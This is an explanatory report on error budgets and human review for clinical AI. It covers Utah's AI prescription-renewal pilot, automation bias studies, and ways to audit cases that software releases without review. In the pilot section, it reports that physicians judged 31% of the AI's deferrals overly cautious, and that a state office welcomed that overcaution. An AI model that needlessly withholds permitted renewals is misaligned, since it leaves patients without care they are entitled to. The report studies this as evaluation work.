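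Even 250 reviews without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1.2%, by the zero-miss rule. The evidence would actually be weaker, because the AI has recommended renewal in only 72% of cases. If 250 patients each made one request, the AI would recommend about 180 renewals, which raises the upper limit to about 1.7%.

The upper limit on the error rate is far higher for any single class of drug. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots. If requests were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of these five, and seven reviews without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 35%. In practice, some drugs are prescribed much more often than others, so a few classes would be well tested and others hardly at all.

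The contract sets no numerical error budget. It names benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but not the levels the software must reach before the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety." Officials will therefore decide what is safe enough after seeing the results, which makes it tempting to accept whatever the software achieved.

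### Five months of results

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study comparing its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent care visits. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and their leading diagnoses in 81%. Both of the company's founders were co-authors, and the study did not test prescription renewals.

The pilot does test the AI's recommendations to renew, and agreement is lower. Physicians agreed with 91% of them during the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

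The 97% figure is generous because a second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and the second would agree with the AI on about 43 of those, leaving 22 that neither physician approved.

The AI would defer the other 280 requests. Physicians considered 69% of such deferrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious, which would be about 87 of the 280. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Utah's AI policy office, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

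A request for more information doesn't prove that a renewal would have hurt anyone. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It did report disagreements, which Doctronic itself had rated as minor to moderate risk at worst. But outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to manipulate the system.

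Agreement with reviewers is a limited measure of an AI's safety. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring if the goal is to match ordinary practice, but if physicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten, their agreement can't confirm an error rate near 1%.

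The reviewers are also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem and the AI didn't ask, both the AI and the reviewer could approve a dangerous renewal. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered requiring access to patients' existing medical records. The slides for the board list changes to the pilot, including better record requirements, outside checks of the reported data and the removal of one drug.

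Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) found that physicians were still reviewing every order in Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot in July, although some early news reports had said the state was already letting AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. The company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but physicians were still reviewing every order in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The AI therefore still renews no prescriptions without review, and nobody has measured how it performs without a physician's approval.

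### The case for the pilot and the objections

The state argues that automatic renewals could lower costs, help patients avoid missing doses and free clinicians for harder cases, especially in rural areas. In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, Doctronic's founders call the status quo the biggest risk, saying that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medication as prescribed.

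They are right that delay should count in the calculation. If a patient stops taking a blood pressure drug while waiting for an appointment, sending the request to a physician did harm. But the 125,000 deaths have many causes. Matt Pavelle, the other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who can't afford the drug. The state acknowledges that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, since it plans to measure most of them in later phases.

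John Whyte, head of the AMA, said that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Critics worry that the software will miss subtle symptoms or drug interactions, and that people with addictions will learn to manipulate it. The American College of Physicians adds that a renewal can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

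How much that chance is worth depends on how clinicians handle renewals now. Doctronic says in its proposal that they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time could catch problems that a physician clicking "approve" would miss. A fair test would compare the AI's renewals with clinicians' actual practice, but the pilot's published figures don't include that comparison.

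In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and complained that nobody had consulted it. The state refused, noting that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the board's objection to the first phase but not to the later phases, which are the reason for running the pilot. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

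Utah has also approved more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three, announced on October 5. In all three, clinicians will review the AI's work at first. Nolla Health's AI will prescribe certain acne treatments to new patients, Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, and August AI will renew existing prescriptions. August AI will start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, and the state has required a formulary ranked by risk. This approach fits the differences in harm between drugs better than treating 192 drugs alike.

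### Does federal law allow it?

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and under the contract Doctronic remains subject to federal law. Sara Gerke, I. Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh examined the consequences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* summarizes the paper and quotes Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois.

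If the software is a medical device, the FDA would normally have to authorize it before Doctronic could offer it to patients, even in a pilot. The company considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

The other question is whether software may authorize a refill at all. Federal law requires authorization by a prescriber, meaning a "practitioner licensed by law", and Gerke reads this as a licensed human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe under certain conditions. Gerke takes the bill as a sign that current law does not let AI prescribe, and says the pilot "might be" a violation.

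In January the FDA declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its purview. By July it had signaled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A decision not to enforce a law doesn't settle what the law means, and a later administration could take a different view. The device issue already applies. The prescriber issue will become more pressing if the pilot reaches its second phase, because for now a licensed physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.

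## How clinicians perform on the cases left to them

The cases that clinicians still decide, such as Utah's prescription renewals, may be harder than average, and clinicians can judge a case differently after seeing the software's conclusion or learning that it reached none. An error budget leaves these cases out, on the assumption that clinicians will decide them safely.

### When the AI abstains

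Researchers often estimate how well clinicians and AI would work together by combining answers that each gave separately, as Konuk and colleagues did with ovarian tumors. This method assumes that a doctor who knows the AI has abstained will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in a preregistered experiment, reported in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*.

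The 259 clinicians worked in hospitals in nine US states and treated patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and serious difficulty in breathing. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of the three. Each clinician read nine cases drawn from 45 real patients. Each case included the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians rated how likely each disease was and chose treatments. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

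Clinicians had no AI predictions for the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see only the reliable ones. In place of a withheld prediction, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you". This group first had to answer a question showing they understood that a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative for the disease.

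The AI made 135 predictions, three for each patient, and 75% were right. The researchers picked 28 to withhold, and only about one in ten of those was right. The table covers the diagnoses behind those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the disease | 39% | 44% | 46% |
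| False diagnoses, among patients without it | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by ten points, and withholding them restored eight. But after the AI abstained, clinicians missed more disease than they had with no AI, with missed diagnoses rising from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18%, and missed treatments rising by 35%. Among 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it, clinicians would miss the disease in seven more patients and wrongly diagnose it in six fewer. Accuracy barely changes because it counts both errors equally. A hospital that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would find this clearly worse than using no AI.

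Jabbour and colleagues offer three explanations, which the experiment can't separate. Despite the test question, some clinicians may have taken the missing AI prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. The AI still showed its other predictions for the same patient, so those diseases may have come to mind more easily. This wouldn't apply to triage software that defers the whole patient. Clinicians also rated these cases as slightly more difficult, 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. That may have led them to reason more slowly and deliberately, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

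The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The 95% confidence intervals for diagnostic accuracy overlap heavily: 56% to 75% without AI, 46% to 66% with wrong predictions and 54% to 73% with predictions withheld. The drop to 56% is still statistically significant because the analysis accounts for differences between clinicians and between patients. The rise in missed treatments is also significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses isn't. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to the differences.

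The clinicians were also answering an online survey, with no patient at risk. The researchers knew the right answers when they chose which predictions to withhold. A real system would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones, so it would probably recover less of the lost accuracy.

In the X-ray example, a drop of one percentage point in the radiologists' sensitivity adds more missed abnormalities than the software misses in total at point A. If the software's deferrals caused a seven-point drop, the radiologists would miss about 139 more abnormalities.

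### Following the AI when it is wrong

The clinicians who saw wrong predictions showed signs of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. An experiment with mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

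| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops of 37 to 60 points probably overstate the harm of wrong suggestions, because they compare them with right suggestions rather than with none. In Jabbour's data, clinicians who saw AI predictions made 85% of diagnoses correctly where the AI was mostly right and 56% where it was mostly wrong, a gap of 29 points. Without AI, accuracy on the same two sets of cases was 80% and 66%. So 14 of the 29 points came from the difference in difficulty between the two sets, five from the help of good predictions and ten from the harm of bad ones.

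*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) suggests even more strongly that the cases themselves were difficult. Physicians did much worse on the chest X-rays that its AI got wrong, but they did about as badly on those X-rays when they saw no AI output. However, physicians who weren't radiologists depended more on the AI, and its wrong predictions misled them more. Training seems to have mattered in Jabbour's experiment too. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy from 72% to 51% among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and from 65% to 59% among physicians, though the study was too small to test the difference between the two groups.

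In ordinary practice, radiologists may come to overrule software less often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists reading more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was good or started checking it less carefully, and it is impossible to tell which from the rejection rates alone.

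Radiologists also varied widely around the average. Some rejected half of the software's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all, so the protection a patient gets from review may depend on who is on duty. Radiologists were also sometimes wrong to overrule the software. When they diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the software. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment can also dissolve a clot, and doctors don't rescan everyone.

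A randomized trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' visits to specialists found no sign that doctors copied its conclusions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content. The result is reassuring about routine visits, but the reported comparison pools all visits. If the chatbot was seldom wrong, doctors could have repeated most of its mistakes without changing the overall pattern of their notes.

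### Approving a draft

An error in an AI-drafted message harms a patient only if the physician who approves the message overlooks it. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of draft letters to people with cancer, explicitly states the usual assumption that expert reviewers will catch every critical error before a letter goes out. It warns that automation bias could cause reviewers to miss such errors, and that reviewers do worse under the pressure of real work.

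The direct way to measure reviewers' miss rate is to plant known errors in some drafts, mix those drafts with sound ones in a realistic inbox, and calculate the share of planted errors that physicians send uncorrected. The rate will depend on the error, since a physician can spot an absurd dose by reading the draft but may have to open the patient's record to see that a test result is out of date. By the zero-miss rule, physicians would have to catch all of 29 planted dangerous errors to show that they let through at most 10% of such errors.

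Studies of AI-drafted replies in actual use mostly measure how often clinicians use or edit the drafts, rather than how well clinicians perform. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots, physicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts.

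Neither figure shows whether errors reach patients. A physician who ignores four out of five drafts may still send a mistake in the fifth, and one who softens the opening sentence may not have checked the dose. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that drafts in a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient conversations often omitted follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. But the study measured how closely drafts matched what physicians would write, so it doesn't show what share of the bad drafts physicians would have approved.

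Careful checking can also use up the time that a draft saves. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by correcting an AI draft. Correcting a summary took about a minute less on average than writing one from scratch, but the confidence interval runs from two and a half minutes less to half a minute more. Referrals took longer with the draft. The New York system generated drafts even for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so staff had more to review for no benefit.

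### One reader or the other

If clinicians handle AI advice badly, one response is to stop giving it to them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, based on experiments in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, and compared their answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

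The AI ranked X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve it. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Triage software would clear many of those confident cases without review and defer the uncertain ones, so showing radiologists its score could make them less accurate on the cases they review.

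To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues model how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

Log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

If radiologists reasoned ideally, *b* and *d* would both equal 1, and they would count only the evidence that the AI adds to their own reading. In the model that best fits the data, they give the AI too little weight, with *b* below *d*, and wrongly treat its opinion as independent of theirs, although both come from the same image.

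A radiologist can underweight the AI and still move too far toward it. In an invented example, a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's score is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, so as independent evidence it would multiply the odds by 4 and raise the chance to 50%. But the score mostly reflects the same shadow the radiologist saw, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.5, which gives 27%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5) doubles the odds and arrives at 33%.

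The researchers then compare three ways to handle a case: AI alone, radiologist alone, or radiologist with AI. For each level of the AI's score, they choose the option with the lowest combined cost of errors and radiologist time. This assigns most patients to either AI alone or a radiologist alone. Many more would have gone to a radiologist with AI if the radiologists had combined the information correctly, so better training could change which option is best.

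The argument supports rule-out triage in principle, where the law allows it, but it doesn't show that any particular miss rate is acceptable. The experiments measured agreement with specialists rather than confirmed disease, and the main analysis covers only two broad kinds of abnormality. The AI dates from 2019 and used only images. Radiologists might add less to a newer system that also uses the patient's history.

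Radiologists can be better than algorithms on some cases even when they are no better on average. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), radiologists didn't consistently beat eight algorithms at reading chest X-rays, but in a group making up 29.6% of the cases, they were better than all eight at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A hospital would want to send cases like those to its radiologists, and an algorithm's low confidence score may not be the best way to find them.

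The proposal to divide the work also conflicts with Jabbour's result. Agarwal's unaided radiologists read X-rays with no AI output, whereas in practice they would read cases that an AI had examined and handed back. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) acknowledge that earlier research on dividing work, including Agarwal's radiology study, does not account for how people's beliefs and effort change with the cases they receive.

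They tested complete systems on a different task, in which members of the public judged whether statements were true. In the best design, the AI settled the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest along with its assessment. Leaving out the assessment made no detectable difference. This supports giving uncertain cases to unaided people, but a mistake in fact-checking led only to a wrong label. The experiment also weighted both kinds of error equally, so a shift from false alarms to misses, like the one among Jabbour's clinicians, would not have counted against a design.

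### A different pile of X-rays

Releasing mostly normal images necessarily raises the proportion of abnormal ones among those left for clinicians. In the X-ray example, 20% of all images are abnormal, compared with 26% of those remaining at point A and 32% at point B. The change can be far greater. In the Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues, 29% of all the X-rays were normal, but only 4% of those left for radiologists would have been normal at the vendor's default threshold and 17% at the conservative one.

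The remaining cases are probably harder too, though the evidence is indirect. Clinicians without AI did 14 points worse on the diagnoses that Jabbour's AI got wrong than on the others. But triage software defers cases when its confidence score is low, and these are not necessarily the cases it would get wrong. The atelectasis results also show that radiologists can do relatively well on cases that are difficult for algorithms.

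How a higher share of abnormal images affects radiologists is mostly conjecture. They might become more alert because they find something more often. They might also start to see disease where there is none, or lose their sense of what a healthy chest looks like, which could matter most for trainees. A day without easy cases could be more tiring. Neither Jabbour's experiment nor Agarwal's radiology study varied the share of abnormal cases.

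A hospital can at least avoid rushing the remaining work. If a normal X-ray takes two minutes to read and an abnormal one takes four, releasing 22.6% of the X-rays at point A saves only 19% of the reading time. A hospital that cut radiologists' hours by 22.6% would leave them with about 4% less time than they need to read a harder set of images.

### Making review work

As a safeguard, clinicians could record their own opinion before they see the AI's, but this may not be enough if they can then change it. In Agarwal's study, radiologists judged many X-rays both with and without AI, and some always gave their unaided opinion first. In the pooled results, seeing the AI's prediction still made radiologists less accurate where they had been confident that nothing was wrong. A hospital could instead keep the first opinion and send disagreements with the AI to a second radiologist. That would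 require another reading and would not catch abnormalities that the AI and the first radiologist both missed.

Some evidence supports giving reasons for a deferral. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a language model that looks for spinal disorders in written MRI reports. When it defers a case, it gives a probability and its best reason for and against the disorder. Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 cases where the model was least certain. They answered first, and if their answer differed from the model's, they saw its reasoning and could reconsider.

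Every participant became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers also depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But the study didn't compare them with people who learned only that the model disagreed, which might have been enough to prompt a useful second look. Participants also never saw the model's reasoning when they and the model agreed on a wrong answer. The benefit may not extend to radiologists reading images, since uncertain predictions made Agarwal's radiologists perform worse.

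In rule-out triage, radiologists know even without a deferral message that each X-ray still in the queue is one the software declined to release. A bare notice of deferral did no good in Jabbour's experiment, and radiologists would need to learn what a deferral means, ideally from figures on how many of the deferred X-rays turn out to be abnormal.

A minimum time per case is easy to enforce but less well supported. It would stop a physician from approving 50 drafts in a minute, but a timer can't detect whether the physician has opened the patient's record. If Jabbour and colleagues are right that deliberate reasoning contributed to the missed diagnoses, extra time might not help with difficult cases either.

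A hospital could measure the quality of review directly by adding old X-rays with confirmed abnormalities to the queue, some with a falsely reassuring AI score, and recording how many the radiologists catch. These seeded cases would have to be rare and realistic. In the second part of the mammography experiment, almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, and a radiologist who met that many errors at work would soon stop trusting the software.

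Measuring sensitivity takes a long time because abnormalities are rare. A radiologist who catches 80 of 100 seeded abnormalities could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 71% to 87%. To reliably detect a seven-point drop from 80%, a hospital would need nearly 600 seeded cases before introducing the software and as many afterward, so it would have to pool results across its radiologists.

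## Checking released cases after deployment

Seeded X-rays measure only how well radiologists review the cases sent to them. No one reviews the released cases, so a hospital can exceed its error budget for months without noticing. Nash and colleagues point out that the usual discrepancy audits, which compare radiologists' reports with a later opinion, stop working for X-rays that software reports alone. The hospital therefore has to search the released cases for missed findings.

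### Where evidence of a miss comes from

| Source | Usual delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading a random sample | Days to weeks | The second reader overlooks some disease too |
| Disease registries | A year or more | They cover few diseases besides cancer, and some of those cancers began after the X-ray |
| Return visits | Weeks to months | Some patients go to another hospital or never come back |
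| Complaints and incident reports | Unpredictable | Someone has to notice the error and report it |

Nash and colleagues consider incident reports insufficient because people report so few problems with medical devices. Return visits are more useful if somebody counts them systematically. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for DERM, Skin Analytics software that sorts skin lesions at British hospitals. The service counts a miss if a patient returns within six months of discharge and the same lesion proves to be cancer, so it does not count a melanoma if the patient returns after eight months. Three dermatologists and an AI expert look for the cause of each miss.

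Evidence from later diagnoses arrives slowly, and a hospital can delay it further by waiting for a fixed follow-up date. *CGR-CUSUM* compares ways of monitoring hospitals for failed implants. Charts that recorded whether each implant had failed within a year raised alarms about a year later than charts that counted each failure as it happened. However, the faster charts flagged a different set of hospitals.

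Only rereading a random sample of released cases gives an error rate within weeks. Laboratories learned this with Pap smears. Published false-negative rates for the test range from under 1% to 93%, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Some studies divided the missed smears by all negative smears instead of all abnormal ones, and some did not choose the slides at random. US laboratories must now rescreen 10% of the smears they read as negative, including some from women at higher risk.

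### Rereading a tenth of the releases

Suppose the 10,000 X-rays in the running example are one month's work. At point A the software releases 2,260 of them, including 20 misses, and the hospital has a radiologist reread a random 10%, or 226. A radiologist who never makes a mistake should find about two misses in the sample, or about four if the software's error rate doubles.

Two misses and four are hard to tell apart in a single month, because chance alone often produces four when the average is two. If the hospital sets its alarm at six or more misses, false alarms occur in under 2% of ordinary months. But that threshold detects the doubling in only about 21% of months, so detection takes nearly five months on average. By then the software has released more than 90 extra patients with an abnormality.

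| Share reread | X-rays reread a month | Misses expected, before and after doubling | Alarm at | False alarms, share of months | Chance of catching the doubling each month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 113 | 1 and 2 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% | 7.0 months |
| 10% | 226 | 2 and 4 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 4.7 months |
| 20% | 452 | 4 and 8 | 9 | 2.1% | 41% | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 1,130 | 10 and 20 | 18 | 1.4% | 70% | 1.4 months |

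Carrying evidence over from one month to the next helps a little. In a cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*, the hospital could subtract three from each month's count of misses and add the result to a running total that never drops below zero. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches four, the hospital gets a false alarm about once in seven years instead of once in five, and it catches the doubling after 4.2 months on average instead of 4.7. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the general aim of such charts as holding false alarms below a set rate and then making the delay as short as possible.

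Hospitals don't usually choose a sampling rate this way. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* describes a service that reads scans for England's screening program. It rereads a random 5% of the scans its radiologists report as negative, balanced by site and radiologist. Without this check, nobody would look at those patients' lungs again for 24 months. The service chose 5% because an earlier trial had used it and because it adds little work. Those reasons are sensible, but they don't take into account how long a problem could go unnoticed.

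### When the second reader makes mistakes

Radiologists also miss abnormalities when they reread X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues cite sensitivities of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists reading chest X-rays, depending on their experience and the disease. If the rereader catches 80% of abnormalities, rereading the 226 X-rays will reveal an average of 1.6 AI misses in an ordinary month and 3.2 after the AI's miss rate doubles. An alarm set at six misses then goes off in only about 10% of months after the doubling, and the average wait grows to more than nine months. A hospital that knows its rereader's sensitivity can set the alarm at five, which recovers most of the lost detection speed, and divide the count by 0.8 to estimate the true number of misses.

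It seldom knows that figure for low-scoring X-rays, whose abnormalities may be harder to see than seeded ones. Gill (2012) described the result in a comment on Pap smears to a US advisory committee: "The worse the rescreening, the better the screening appears to be."

False alarms by the rereader are an even bigger problem. A radiologist who wrongly calls 5% of normal X-rays abnormal would flag about 11 of the 224 normal ones in the sample, which has only two real misses. So a second radiologist or a CT scan needs to confirm every suspected miss before it counts.

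### Sampling near the threshold

The hospital could reread the X-rays most likely to have been released by mistake. Suppose 16 of the 20 misses are among the 565 releases, a quarter of the total, whose scores came closest to the threshold. If the radiologist draws the whole sample of 226 X-rays from that quarter, it should contain about six misses instead of two. An alarm set at 13 misses would then catch a doubling in about half of all months, after an average wait of two months, without adding to the radiologist's work. The radiologist would also find more patients who need to be called back.

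*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) argues for choosing cases in a similar way. Confirmed diagnoses are slow and expensive to get, and the paper notes that earlier methods for monitoring with few of them select cases uniformly at random.

A sample taken only from cases near the threshold can't be used to estimate the error rate for all releases, and it would miss a new kind of error in cases with low scores. If a fault in one X-ray room pushed every score there toward zero, the software would release ill patients with scores far below the threshold, and none of them would be in the sample.

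A compromise is to sample both groups at known rates and weight the results. If reviewers check 150 of the 565 X-rays near the threshold and 76 of the other 1,695, each miss they find in the first group represents about four misses among the month's releases, and each miss in the second represents about 22. The estimate is correct on average but varies widely, because one miss in the second group raises it by more than the usual monthly total.

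### Why error rates drift

The software's error rate can change after deployment when hospitals replace scanners, vendors update software, or doctors change whom they refer. Sometimes it changes even though the software stays the same. If the share of abnormal X-rays in the example rises from 20% to 30%, the miss rate at point A stays at 1%, but the released-case error rate rises from 0.9% to 1.5%.

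In a well-documented case from a Scottish breast screening program, equipment upgrades changed an AI's recall rate. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial product, on mammograms from 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. At the vendor's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, while the program's own readers recalled 5.0%. After the vendor set a new threshold for the site, the researchers noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped on different dates for different mammography machines. Each jump coincided with an upgrade to that machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterward. Mia itself had not changed, and the human first reader's recall rate barely changed.

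Separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade brought the recall rate to 13.0%. They also increased the number of missed cancers from five to 26 of the 303 found at screening, lowering sensitivity for these cancers from 98.3% to 91.4%.

The upgrade raised Mia's scores, which creates more work but doesn't cause cancers to be missed. An upgrade that lowered scores would make rule-out software release more patients, possibly including some with cancer, and staff might notice only that they had fewer cases to review.

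Google's mammography software had a similar problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a test at 12 sites, in which the software did not affect care, revealed a shift in the data that required a new threshold. Updates to the AI can also change scores. In a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*, a new version gave its highest score to more of the cancers found at screening but made no difference for interval cancers.

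### Signals that need no diagnosis

Because confirmed diagnoses arrive late, hospitals can also track measures available the same day. The simplest is coverage, the share of X-rays the software releases. If that share is normally 22.6% and rises to 30% one week, something has changed, even if no one has found a miss.

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe daily, weekly and yearly checks on 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, none of which works without human involvement. Weekly counts showed that one algorithm had stopped running because someone had renamed a type of scan and the system no longer recognized it. Another kept failing on scans from new CT machines, whose images were larger and more finely sliced than those it was built for. These failures were easy to detect because the software produced no result, but a wrong score is harder to detect because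 it looks like any other score.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for detecting subtler changes, running two commercial products on old chest X-rays from two NHS trusts. The system checks for unusual images, for changes in how often the software reports each finding, and for changes in how often readers agree with the software. The second check uses a CUSUM adjusted for patients' age and sex and tuned to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a finding. The software's output was mostly stable, but readers at one site agreed with it increasingly often over three months, which may indicate automation bias. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The system deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted the second site's, so the first two checks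 have results from only one site.

In a simulation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, a CUSUM chart took no more than two days to detect a rise in the share of unsuitable images from under 1% to between 3% and 5%. But a change in the images doesn't necessarily cause misses. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborns in poor condition, advises checking the data for mistakes before looking for any other cause of an alarm. These alarms can't replace rereading X-rays, so they are best used to decide when to reread more of them.

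### Launching in stages

A cautious hospital can introduce automated release in three stages. The software first runs silently, then proposes releases that a clinician checks, and finally releases patients itself while clinicians reread a sample of the cases. Utah's prescription pilot uses the last two stages. In South Birmingham, Mia ran silently for eight months alongside the usual two readers (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*).

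At the two hospitals that Thomas and colleagues studied, a dermatologist checked every patient the DERM software marked for discharge, and did so within 48 hours.

| DERM version | Patients marked for discharge | Sent on by the second reader | Skin cancers among those sent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,561 | 583 (37%) | 12 |
| B | 1,783 | 734 (41%) | 0 |

With no cancers found in 1,783 patients, the zero-miss rule puts version B's error rate below about 0.17%. That assumes the second readers overlooked nothing, but most patients they agreed to discharge had no biopsy to confirm they were cancer-free. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) note in a commentary on the paper that the company introduced version B partway through the study. Results for version A can't establish that version B is safe, so the software should return to an earlier stage after a major update.

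The second readers sent on 734 of version B's patients without finding any cancers, which removed two-fifths of the possible saving. However, an evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, an English health research group, found that the second readers' review reassured staff and patients, and some staff opposed removing it.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting DERM with a second reader and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence", but it does not define confidence with a number. In the X-ray example, where the true error rate is 0.9%, a hospital would need about nine months of full review to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. A hospital that relied on its general impression would probably stop full review sooner.

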